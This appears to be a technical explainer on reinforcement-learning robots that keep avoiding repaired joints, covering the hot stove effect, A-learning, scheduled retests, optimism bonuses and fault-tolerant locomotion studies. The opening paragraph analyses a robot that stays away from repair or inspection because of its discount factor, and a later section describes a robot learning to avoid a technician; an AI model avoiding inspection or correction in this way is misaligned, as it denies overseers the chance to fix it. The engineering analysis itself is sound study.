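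Finally, a robot can avoid repair or inspection. Unlike an interruption, a repair can raise the robot's later reward, but the robot has to give up some work first. Suppose a worn robot earns 0.6 per step, and a mechanic can restore it to 1 per step after 20 steps without reward. With discount factor γ, the return is 0.6/(1 − γ) if the robot keeps working and γ²⁰/(1 − γ) if it goes to the mechanic. At γ = 0.99 these values are 60 and 82, so the robot goes. At γ = 0.9 they are 6 and 1.2, so it stays away. More data would not change that choice, because the estimates are already correct. A robot with γ = 0.99 might also stay away if its training episodes always ended during the repair, because its data would include the lost work but not the benefit.

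### Why a low estimate lasts

Suppose a mechanic has repaired a joint, and using it is now worth 4. The agent still estimates its value at 1, from when the joint was faulty, and another action is worth 3. A greedy agent always takes the other action, so it never tries the joint and its estimate stays at 1.

Random exploration eventually corrects the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate after n trials is

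4 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ

This is 2.95 after ten trials and 3.06 after eleven. If the agent has four actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, it tries the joint on 2.5% of its visits to this state. Eleven trials therefore take about 440 visits, and the agent loses about 400 points compared with one that returned to the joint immediately.

An overestimate disappears much faster. If the agent values the joint at 4 when it is really worth 1, the agent uses the joint on almost every visit, and the estimate drops below 3 after four trials. This error lasts for four or five visits, compared with 440 for an estimate that is 3 points too low.

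Other settings make the delay longer. If the robot averages all its results and has 1,000 trials from the faulty period, it needs about 2,000 new trials, which take about 80,000 visits. If the joint is useful only in a place that the robot also avoids, the robot may need one random move to enter and another to use the joint. Both happen on about one occasion in 1,600, so eleven trials take about 17,600 occasions.

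Policy-gradient methods have a similar weakness, because they can reinforce only actions that they sample. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this in small language models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. When the right action was rare, the model in each training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether the model learned it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the right action won, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning. If the action wins once in 1,000 attempts and each group contains 16 attempts, only 1.6% of groups include a win, so it would take about 2,200 groups to get 35 with a win. The threshold varied with the learning rate and model size, so the figure of 35 can't be applied to robots.

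### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March called this pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples* traces the idea to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, but will not jump on a cold one either.

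Denrell and March showed that learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or new ones. This can happen without any fault or repair. Suppose using the joint has always earned 4 on average, but single rewards have a standard deviation of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a run of low rewards will sometimes push it below 3, and a greedy agent will then permanently stop using the healthy joint.

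A lower learning rate makes such accidents rarer. But Denrell and March point out that a slower learner also persists longer with options that really are bad, such as using a joint that has just broken.

The bias also arises when a learner samples an option less after poor results, without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is above 0 but only one more if it is below. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and about 59% are below 0. They skew low because one new sample corrects a low initial average much less than ten correct a high one.

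Denrell proved that the bias appears for any distribution of rewards if a better first impression always leads to more samples. It also appears with a constant learning rate, so an agent that explores occasionally can still be biased. Bayesian learning removes only part of the problem. When rewards and prior beliefs both follow normal distributions, Bayesian learners are right on average, but more than half of them still finish with an estimate below the prior mean.

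### An algorithm that never reverses its avoidance

Some algorithms are designed to make avoidance permanent. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) analyses one called A-learning. The agent sees only some features of its situation, such as "rough floor" or "arm extended". Its only feedback is a signal when something bad happens, with no numerical reward.

The agent starts with a list of every pairing of a feature and an action. It may take any action that is paired on the list with at least one current feature. If a bad signal follows, the program deletes the pairings of that action with all the features present and restarts the task. It does the same if the action leads to a dead end, where the agent has no allowed action.

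Ameloot justifies this severity by arguing that a learner with a constant learning rate may never settle. He simulated an action whose reward switched between 5 and −10 every 800 trials. The Q-learning estimate kept swinging between the two values, whereas A-learning would drop the action at its first bad signal.

Because the list can only shrink, it eventually stops changing. Ameloot defines a strategy as a policy that never leads to a bad signal or a dead end, and he proved two results about the final list:

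- If a strategy exists for a starting state, the agent still has an allowed action there.
- If the agent still has an allowed action in a starting state, every later attempt from that state avoids bad signals and dead ends.

Both results assume that the task stays the same. If a repair only removes dangers, only the second guarantee still holds. Suppose a faulty motor once produced a bad signal after every action in the starting state. The list for that state is then empty, so the repaired robot will never move again, even though a strategy now exists.

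A-learning also doesn't distinguish the cause of the damage from what accompanied it. If a motor fails on a rough floor while a technician is in view, the feature "technician" also stops allowing the action the robot was taking. The robot can then take that action near the technician only if another feature allows it.

### Comparisons with people and animals

In people and animals, a learned fear usually fades if the feared event stops happening. Psychologists call this extinction, and avoidance can prevent it. A person who always leaves early never finds out that nothing would have happened if they had stayed, and may think that leaving prevented the feared event.

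Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, tested how false beliefs persist when people choose their own evidence. Participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. Of the first 16 draws, 12 came from one bag and 4 from the other, which led people to think that the bags differed. They then chose freely between the bags for 84 draws.

In an experiment with 301 people, one colour of ball took away points and the other did nothing. The false belief disappeared when 75% of the balls took away points, but it persisted when only 25% did. In a similar experiment with gains instead of losses, it did not persist at either rate.

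Missing data can explain only part of this result. Where the belief persisted, participants still chose the less favoured bag 40% of the time on average. An agent that tried its repaired joint that often would correct its estimate in about 28 visits. Some participants may have stuck to one bag, but Vanlooy and colleagues also suggest that people credited each avoided loss to their choice of bag, when the real reason was that losses were rare.

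Rehabilitation specialists call a related pattern learned non-use. After a stroke, a patient may stop using a weak arm because early attempts fail, and still neglect it after some strength has returned. One treatment restrains the good arm so that the patient has to practise with the weak one. An engineer could similarly block the robot's alternative action so that it has to use the joint. Eleven forced trials would be enough for a greedy agent to keep using the joint afterwards, but after only ten, the joint's estimate would be 2.95 and the agent would drop it again.

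The comparison between people and robots has limits. Practice can strengthen a person's weak arm, but it only wears out a robot's joint. An extinguished fear can return in a new setting, whereas a Q-table entry returns to its old value only if the bad results recur. People can also explain to themselves why nothing bad happened, and Q-learning has no equivalent.

### Retesting on a schedule

An engineer can make the agent retry neglected actions at fixed intervals. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) combines these retries with a program that checks the results for changes. When the program detects a change, the agent discards all its data and starts learning again.

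With four actions and 10% of visits set aside for tests, each action gets one test every 40 visits, the same rate as with random exploration, so the advantage comes from the detector. If using a joint has always earned a reward of about 1 and now earns 4, a detector might need only a few tests to register the change, while the ordinary update needs eleven trials. In *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, Veness, Hutter and colleagues (2025) weigh many possible restart times at once instead of using a detector. They note that no method can work well if the changes come too quickly for the agent to use what it has learned.

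A schedule also stops the learner from choosing its own evidence. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people who spent longer looking at the option they had first chosen were less likely to change their minds, but only when they controlled the sampling.

If the joint is still faulty and worth 1 point, each test gives up 2 points. If each test also has a 1% chance of causing a breakdown that loses 500 points, the expected loss is 7 points per test, or 77 for eleven tests. A repaired joint would earn 1 extra point per visit. If there is an even chance that someone has repaired it, testing is worthwhile only when the robot expects more than about 77 further visits.

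The engineer can reduce the number of tests by doubling the interval after each failed test. If the interval starts at 40 visits, the robot runs 7 tests over 10,000 visits instead of 250. But it would take much longer to detect a late repair. If a mechanic fixed the joint just after the seventh test, the next test would be more than 5,000 visits away.

How often an agent should test a joint depends on why its results vary. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that exploration becomes more valuable when the true values change more, and less valuable when single results are noisier. An agent should therefore test a joint that mechanics service every week more often than one that nobody touches. If the joint's rewards vary widely from trial to trial, each test gives less information.

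Some situations are too dangerous for careless tests. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers agents that can act or abstain and whose losses have no upper limit. If such an agent can meet situations arbitrarily far from its experience, a single incautious trial can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is that unfamiliar, the best policy is always to abstain. A robot's losses are usually limited, but an engineer may still want to forbid retests near people.

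### Optimism about neglected actions

Another remedy adds to an action's estimate a bonus that grows until the agent takes the action again. Suppose the bonus is 0.1√n, where n is the number of visits since the agent last took the action. After 400 visits the bonus reaches 2, which raises the joint's estimate from 1 to the alternative's 3. Each good result narrows the gap and shortens the next wait, so the eleven trials take about 1,250 visits in total.

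This is slower than random exploration, but it does less harm if the joint is still faulty, because the agent tries it once every 400 visits instead of once every 40. The bonus also delays actions with the lowest estimates longest, so an action with an estimate of −50 would wait about 281,000 visits. It does not protect against a rare disaster that has not yet lowered the estimate, and because the bonus keeps growing, the agent will eventually retry even the most dangerous actions.

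Starting training with optimistic value estimates is not enough, because the agent's experience lowers them before the repair. The standard upper confidence bound (UCB) method also adds a bonus for uncertainty, but its designers assumed that the values of actions never change. Huang and colleagues point out that it tries inferior actions too rarely to detect quickly when one improves.

Some recent methods instead lower uncertain estimates. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) does this to stop the critic from overestimating values. The critic's targets already include lowered estimates of later values, so the reductions build up from step to step. In a simple navigation task, this made the agent go around a danger zone instead of straight to its goal. The demonstration used one run per setting, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it reliably. A robot trained this way could take long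 detours around a harmless place if its results there had varied widely.

### Telling the agent about a repair

If a mechanic reports the repair, the agent doesn't have to discover it. A program can reset the joint's estimate to its old value of 4, and a greedy agent will use the joint again immediately. If the state includes the joint's condition, the agent can go back to its table entries for an intact joint.

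If the report is false and the joint is still worth 1, the agent makes four bad trials before its estimate drops below 3, and loses 8 points. With the same 1% chance of a 500-point breakdown per trial, the total expected loss is 28 points. A true report saves about 400 points compared with random exploration, so the agent should act on reports even if only one in ten is true. If a breakdown lost the agent 50,000 points, about five in six reports would have to be true to justify acting on them.

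The reset value can be a little too high, because the agent quickly corrects overestimates of actions it uses. The agent still has to relearn whatever the repair changed. Huang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the reward that any learner loses in the worst case. The bound grows with the square root of the number of periods between changes, and it applies even to a learner that knows when the changes happen.

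### Separating the cause from what accompanied it

A robot may learn to avoid a technician because the technician tends to be there when its motor fails. Suppose half of all days are hot, and the motor fails on 30% of hot days and 2% of cool ones. The technician is present on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool days, but has no effect on the motor. The motor then fails on 24.4% of days when the technician is present and 7.6% of days when the technician is absent.

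An agent that records only the technician's presence will learn to treat the technician as dangerous, but if it also records the temperature, it will find the same failure rate on hot days whether or not the technician is there.

*Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (2020) shows the same error in the other direction. An agent trained on data that omitted a relevant part of the situation overestimated the reward for one move and planned a route to a place where it earned less than it could have elsewhere.

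If the log already contains the temperature, the engineer can compare hot days with and without the technician without running new tests. Otherwise, the engineer has to vary the technician's presence deliberately, which exposes the robot to the real danger during the test. Twenty test days in hot weather would cause about six motor failures. Testing only on cool days would cause fewer than one on average, but it wouldn't show whether the technician makes a difference when the motor is hot.

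## Training in advance for faults

Engineers can train a robot on thousands of simulated faults before it starts work. Its weights then stay fixed, and when a real fault occurs, it chooses actions that worked for similar faults in training. A robot that instead learns while it works discovers a fault through failed movements, and may keep avoiding a joint long after a mechanic has repaired it.

### Three ways to prepare a policy

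Suppose a joint has to deliver a torque of 6 newton-metres, and its health, which multiplies the commanded torque, is equally likely to be 1 or 0.6. If a designer trains one policy for both conditions and gives it no information about which one applies, the command with the lowest average squared error is about 7.1 newton-metres. A healthy joint then delivers 7.1, which is too much, and a weak one delivers 4.2, which is too little.

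A policy that remembers recent steps can do better. If it commands 6 and the joint delivers 3.6, it can infer a health of 0.6 and command 10 from then on. Only the first command is wrong, and the policy's weights don't change.

The designer could also train a specialist policy for each condition and then combine the policies. Each specialist learns an easier task, but the combined controller still has to identify which condition applies.

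The differences are smaller in practice because a legged robot's policy usually observes the joint angles and its own previous command. Even without a longer memory, the policy has some evidence when a leg lags behind its command.

### What fault training costs a healthy robot

The compromise can be large, as You and colleagues found with simulated Go1 robots. Their policies had no fault estimate and no memory beyond the previous command. The researchers trained the policies on 44 of the 66 possible pairs of joints and tested them on the other 22. During training, both joints in a pair were healthy in 30% of cases, had 5% to 20% of their torque in 50%, and had no torque in 20%.

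| Training | Network | Return when healthy | Return with two degraded joints | Upright with two degraded joints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy robots only | Ordinary | 33.88 | 16.89 | 69% |
| With faults | Ordinary | 24.85 | 19.98 | 88% |
| With faults | Structured by body part | 27.17 | 22.40 | 94% |

With the ordinary network, fault training lowered a healthy robot's return by 9 points and raised a degraded robot's by 3, so it would improve the average return only if the robot were degraded more than about three-quarters of the time. With the structured network, the threshold is about 55%. Both fault-trained policies also fell much less often, and the return may understate how serious a fall is for a real machine.

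The ordinary fault-trained policy followed speed commands about equally badly on healthy and degraded robots, with errors of 0.31 and 0.32. The policy that trained and ran on healthy robots had an error of 0.05. The fault-trained policy seems to have learned one cautious gait for every condition.

The structured network groups the joints into five units, one for each leg and one for the ring of hips, and passes information through these units. This structure did not help by itself. When You and colleagues trained both networks only on healthy robots, the structured one had a slightly lower return than the ordinary one on degraded robots. After fault training, its advantage on healthy robots is uncertain because its return varied a lot between the three training runs.

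### Inferring which joint has failed

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion with Impaired Joints Using Random Joint Masking* (Kim, Shin and Kim, 2024) uses a method that several later studies build on or use for comparison. During training, the program picks a joint at random and sets both its torque and the policy's action for it to zero. A teacher network receives the true condition of the joints and turns it into a short list of numbers, z, which the policy uses to choose its actions.

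The real robot has no access to the true condition. A student network therefore looks at the last 30 observations and produces its own list, ẑ. Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖²

After training, the policy uses ẑ in place of z. Training starts with healthy robots. Each time the average reward is high enough, the program adds a new type of failure, first of the knee, then of the joint that swings the leg forward, and finally of the joint that moves the leg sideways.

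Kim and colleagues added these parts one at a time and measured how much the simulated robot's speed differed from the commanded 1 metre per second.

| Training | Error with no fault | Error with a locked front-left joint | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No faults | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Random faults | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Random faults and student network | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Random faults, student network and gradual introduction | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

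Training with random faults alone reduced the average error but doubled the error for locked front-left joints. The student network corrected this but made healthy walking worse, and introducing faults gradually recovered most of that loss. A single network can therefore handle many conditions without making a healthy robot walk much worse. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

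The network in *DreamFLEX* (Lee, Nahrendra and colleagues, 2025) explicitly estimates whether each joint is faulty. It outputs a number f for each joint, close to 0 if the joint seems normal and close to 1 if it seems faulty. The loss is −log f for a faulty joint and −log(1 − f) for a normal one. If a joint is faulty, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes have a large effect on training.

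The policy receives these estimates, and an additional layer uses them to rescale the policy's other inputs. On rough simulated ground, the average speed error was 0.281 metres per second without fault estimates, 0.243 with them as an extra input, and 0.179 with the rescaling as well. The exact gain is doubtful because the errors without estimates differed by no more than about 0.001 between locked and powerless joints, which is surprising for two such different faults. The full method's errors differed by up to 0.09 between them.

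In *Contrastive Forward Prediction Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Legged Robots*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict the robot's next state and gave the controller the difference between the prediction and what happened. In principle, this difference can reveal an unlabeled fault, but it does not by itself determine how to compensate.

### The joint-health method

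A label of 0 or 1 cannot distinguish a joint that has lost a third of its strength from a dead one. Zhang and colleagues' method instead collects the health values of a robot's J joints, each from 0 to 1, in a health vector h. An estimator called HealthNet learns to infer this vector at the same time as the policy learns to use it. Each training step works as follows:

1. The simulator holds the true health h, which usually stays the same for a whole episode.
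2. HealthNet takes the last ten observations and commands, together with the current observation, and outputs an estimate ĥ.
3. The policy receives the current observation and ĥ, and selects a command.
4. The simulator multiplies each part of the command by the true health and moves the robot.
5. The reward trains the policy, and the true health trains HealthNet.

The loss for HealthNet is the average squared error over the joints:

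L_h = (1/J) Σ (ĥⱼ − hⱼ)²

The program adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual losses for the policy and the value estimates. The loss counts every joint equally, whatever its importance for the task. If HealthNet misjudges only one of a robot's twelve joints, by 0.5, the loss is 0.25/12, or about 0.021. Misjudging every joint by 0.14 gives about the same loss, although one badly misjudged knee may be much more likely to make the robot fall.

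The policy never receives the true health, even in training, so it trains with HealthNet's usual errors. Kim and colleagues trained their policy on the teacher's list, so it was exposed to the student's errors only during testing.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two baselines. One trained only on healthy robots, and the other trained on the same faults as their method, with the same algorithm, network size and training budget, but without HealthNet. The first four rows of the table give average returns and the last three give success rates, all under simulated faults. Walker is a simulated two-legged body that moves in a plane, and the last three tasks use a robot arm.

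| Task | Trained without faults | Trained with faults, no health estimate | Trained with faults and health estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, running | 237 | 267 | 370 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Stacking a cube | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
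| Picking up an object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

The percentage gains in the paper are relative to the baseline that trained without faults. The baseline that trained with faults is a better test of the health estimate, and using it reduces the gain from 56% to 39% for the running Walker and from 250% to 209% for Cassie on flat ground. The gains are still large, but each result averages only three training runs, and this baseline also lacked the ten-step memory.

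Another comparison supports using a separate health estimate for each joint. A policy that received no health estimate reached 74.6% of the full method's performance, and one that received a single number for the whole body reached 82.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which joints were weak.

The method beat the policy trained without faults in 84% of the conditions for Cassie and 82% of those for the arm.

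### Using a weak leg or resting it

The reward determines whether a policy learns to use a weak leg. In *DreamFLEX*, the reward falls when a faulty leg moves away from a set posture or its foot presses on the ground. These penalties keep a limp leg from tripping the robot, but they also teach the policy to rest a leg that could still carry some weight. The designer therefore builds in an avoidance that the policy might otherwise learn by accident.

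In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) object to penalising a policy for using a faulty leg. They trained a policy without this penalty for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In simulation, the robot could still use a leg with a powerless hip joint for balance, but when a knee was powerless, it often walked on the other three legs.

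They found knee failures the hardest to handle, whereas Kim and colleagues found them the least disruptive. Differences in training may explain part of this disagreement. A robot trained to keep off a faulty leg mostly just carries it, and the leg swings most freely when the joint nearest the body has failed. A robot trained to stand on the leg needs the knee. The robots also differ a lot, so this explanation is still a guess.

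A heavy robot cannot recover its balance with very quick steps. Gravina and colleagues therefore gave the policy an extra output, a, which sets the stepping frequency in cycles per second:

frequency = 1.25 + 1.25a

At a = 0.4, for example, the frequency is 1.75. A reward encourages the healthy feet to follow this rhythm. In a simulated test with a failed front knee, the policy raised the frequency when one leg supported the robot and lowered the frequency when two legs did. A version without the frequency output also switched to walking on three legs, but its steps were less regular and its healthy joints accelerated more sharply.

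Gravina and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, trained part of the policy to reproduce information available only in simulation, including which joint has failed. One earlier observation gave most of the benefit of memory, and longer histories added little. The final version uses three observations, which span 0.04 seconds. The usefulness of such a short history agrees with the torque example, where one command and its result were enough to reveal the joint's health. However, every fault in the main tests was a complete loss of power, and a small loss would be harder to tell from sensor noise.

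### Combining specialist policies

Specialist policies are attractive when faults need very different gaits. *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024) describes a controller that learns distinct gaits for healthy, limited and weak joints. Such a controller can keep its normal gait until a fault occurs.

Distillation combines the specialists' skills in one network, the student. In strict imitation, the student learns to copy the specialists' actions. This is a problem when two specialists respond differently to observations that look the same. If one shifts the robot's weight to the left and the other to the right, a student that minimises its squared error will learn the average and shift the weight to neither side.

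In *AcL* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a student policy learns by reinforcement to walk with several powerless joints. It receives a reward for moving in a style similar to that of specialist policies, but can depart from their exact actions if another movement brings a higher reward.

Training a separate specialist for each fault can require too many specialists. A robot with 12 joints needs 12 specialists to cover every single dead joint and another 66 to cover every pair. If each joint can have four levels of damage instead of one, the pairs alone need 1,056. A health vector describes all these cases with 12 numbers, but one policy still has to learn good responses to them.

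### Results on real robots

Researchers usually test faults on a real robot without breaking it. *Saving the Limping* (2022) explains that modifying the hardware can be dangerous, and uses software to hold a joint near its position when the fault began. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* also limits joints in software: the controller pushes back strongly when a joint moves outside a permitted range. These tests use real motors, sensors and ground, but they leave out the heat, friction and loose parts that may come with a broken actuator.

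| Study | Robot and fault | Result on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues | Go1, one locked or powerless joint | 0.97 to 1.32 metres per second, compared with 1.35 when healthy |
| Lee and colleagues | Go1, imposed faults and one overheated leg | Crossed gravel, slopes, 10 cm steps and 15 cm stairs |
| Gravina and colleagues | Kyon, one powerless knee | Walked on flat ground |
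| Zhang and colleagues | None | Simulation only |
| You and colleagues | None | Simulation only |

In the clearest measurement, by Kim and colleagues, a robot kept 72% to 97% of its healthy speed, depending on the joint and the fault. Its policy needed no training after simulation.

During Lee and colleagues' outdoor tests in summer, the motors of the robot's front right leg overheated and stopped working. The network located the fault and the robot kept walking. This is one incident, without a measured speed or a comparison, but it shows that the method can work on a fault that no one had programmed.

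The evidence for Kyon is narrower. In simulation, it climbed stairs and crossed ramps after a fault, using a policy that received the height of the ground around each foot. The real robot could not measure these heights, so the researchers set those inputs to zero and tested it only on flat ground.

Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a legged robot that handles objects with an arm. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot, and report better survival and a larger usable workspace when joints weaken or lock.

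### Why these policies do not learn to prevent faults

In all five studies in the table, the simulator imposes the faults. Gravina and colleagues' program, for example, picks the joint and the time of the fault at random, regardless of how the robot behaves.

This limits what training can teach. Let p(h) be the probability of fault h, and V(π, h) the expected return of policy π with that fault. The average return is the sum of p(h) V(π, h) over all faults. When training changes the policy, this average changes in two ways:

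∇J = Σ p(h) ∇V(π, h) + Σ V(π, h) ∇p(h)

The first sum rewards the policy for performing better under each fault. The second, which would reward the policy for making damaging faults less likely, is zero here because p(h) does not depend on the policy.

Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 12 with healthy joints and 6 with a fault, while a gentle gait earns 10 and 5. The fast gait earns more at any fixed fault rate, so training selects it. But on the real robot, the fast gait might cause a fault in half of all trips and the gentle gait in a tenth. The fast gait would then average 9 and the gentle gait 9.5, which training at a fixed fault rate would not reveal.

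Ordinary penalties may protect the robot somewhat. Gravina and colleagues penalise torque and energy use, which could also keep motors cooler. But the weights of these penalties are unrelated to the chance of a breakdown.

An engineer could teach a policy to prevent faults by simulating their cause. If hard movements heated a simulated motor and heat made it fail, the policy could learn to spare the motor, provided it could observe or infer the temperature. *BLIND*, a student report on two-legged robots, similarly criticizes existing methods for treating sensor and actuator failures as independent random events, although hazards in the environment may cause them.

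### Unfamiliar faults and wrong estimates

A policy can also encounter faults that were not in its training. Lee and colleagues trained on weakened motors with at most 25% of their torque, so a motor with 60% falls between the healthy and faulty cases used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested damaged joints only at health values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.

You et al. went furthest in testing unfamiliar faults. All their test pairs were new to the policy, and some joints had 25% or 50% of their torque, although weak joints in training had at most 20%. Their averages combine all these cases, so they do not show how much the unfamiliar severities affected performance.

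HealthNet's outputs cannot describe some faults. They always lie between 0 and 1, so no value is correct for a motor wired backwards. A locked joint is also a problem because, like a dead joint, it does not respond, but it may hold the leg stiff enough to lean on, whereas a dead joint lets the leg fold. A limp joint would also be unfamiliar to the Go2 and Cassie policies, because their simulated dead joints stayed near a default position.

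Even with a familiar fault, the estimate can be wrong. In the torque example, a policy that mistakes a health of 0.6 for 1 gets 40% too little torque, and one that mistakes a health of 1 for 0.6 gets 67% too much. A policy that rests faulty legs might instead lift a healthy leg after a false alarm, or step on a limp one after missing a fault.

Zhang and colleagues plot true and estimated health for three joints in one example, but they report no overall error for HealthNet and no test with deliberately wrong estimates. An engineer could easily run such a test in simulation by changing one value in ĥ and measuring how much the return falls.

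Resting a joint can also hide its condition. A command of 0 produces a torque of 0 however healthy the joint is, so the result gives no evidence about whether the joint works. After a repair, HealthNet could then keep reporting a weak joint and the policy could keep resting it, even though the policy's weights never change.

The training in these studies does little to reward a policy for checking whether a faulty joint works again. In Gravina and colleagues' study, faults last until the end of the episode, and You and colleagues keep the same faulty pair throughout. If the simulator repaired some joints halfway through an episode, a policy that occasionally moved a joint it had stopped using could earn more reward than one that never did.
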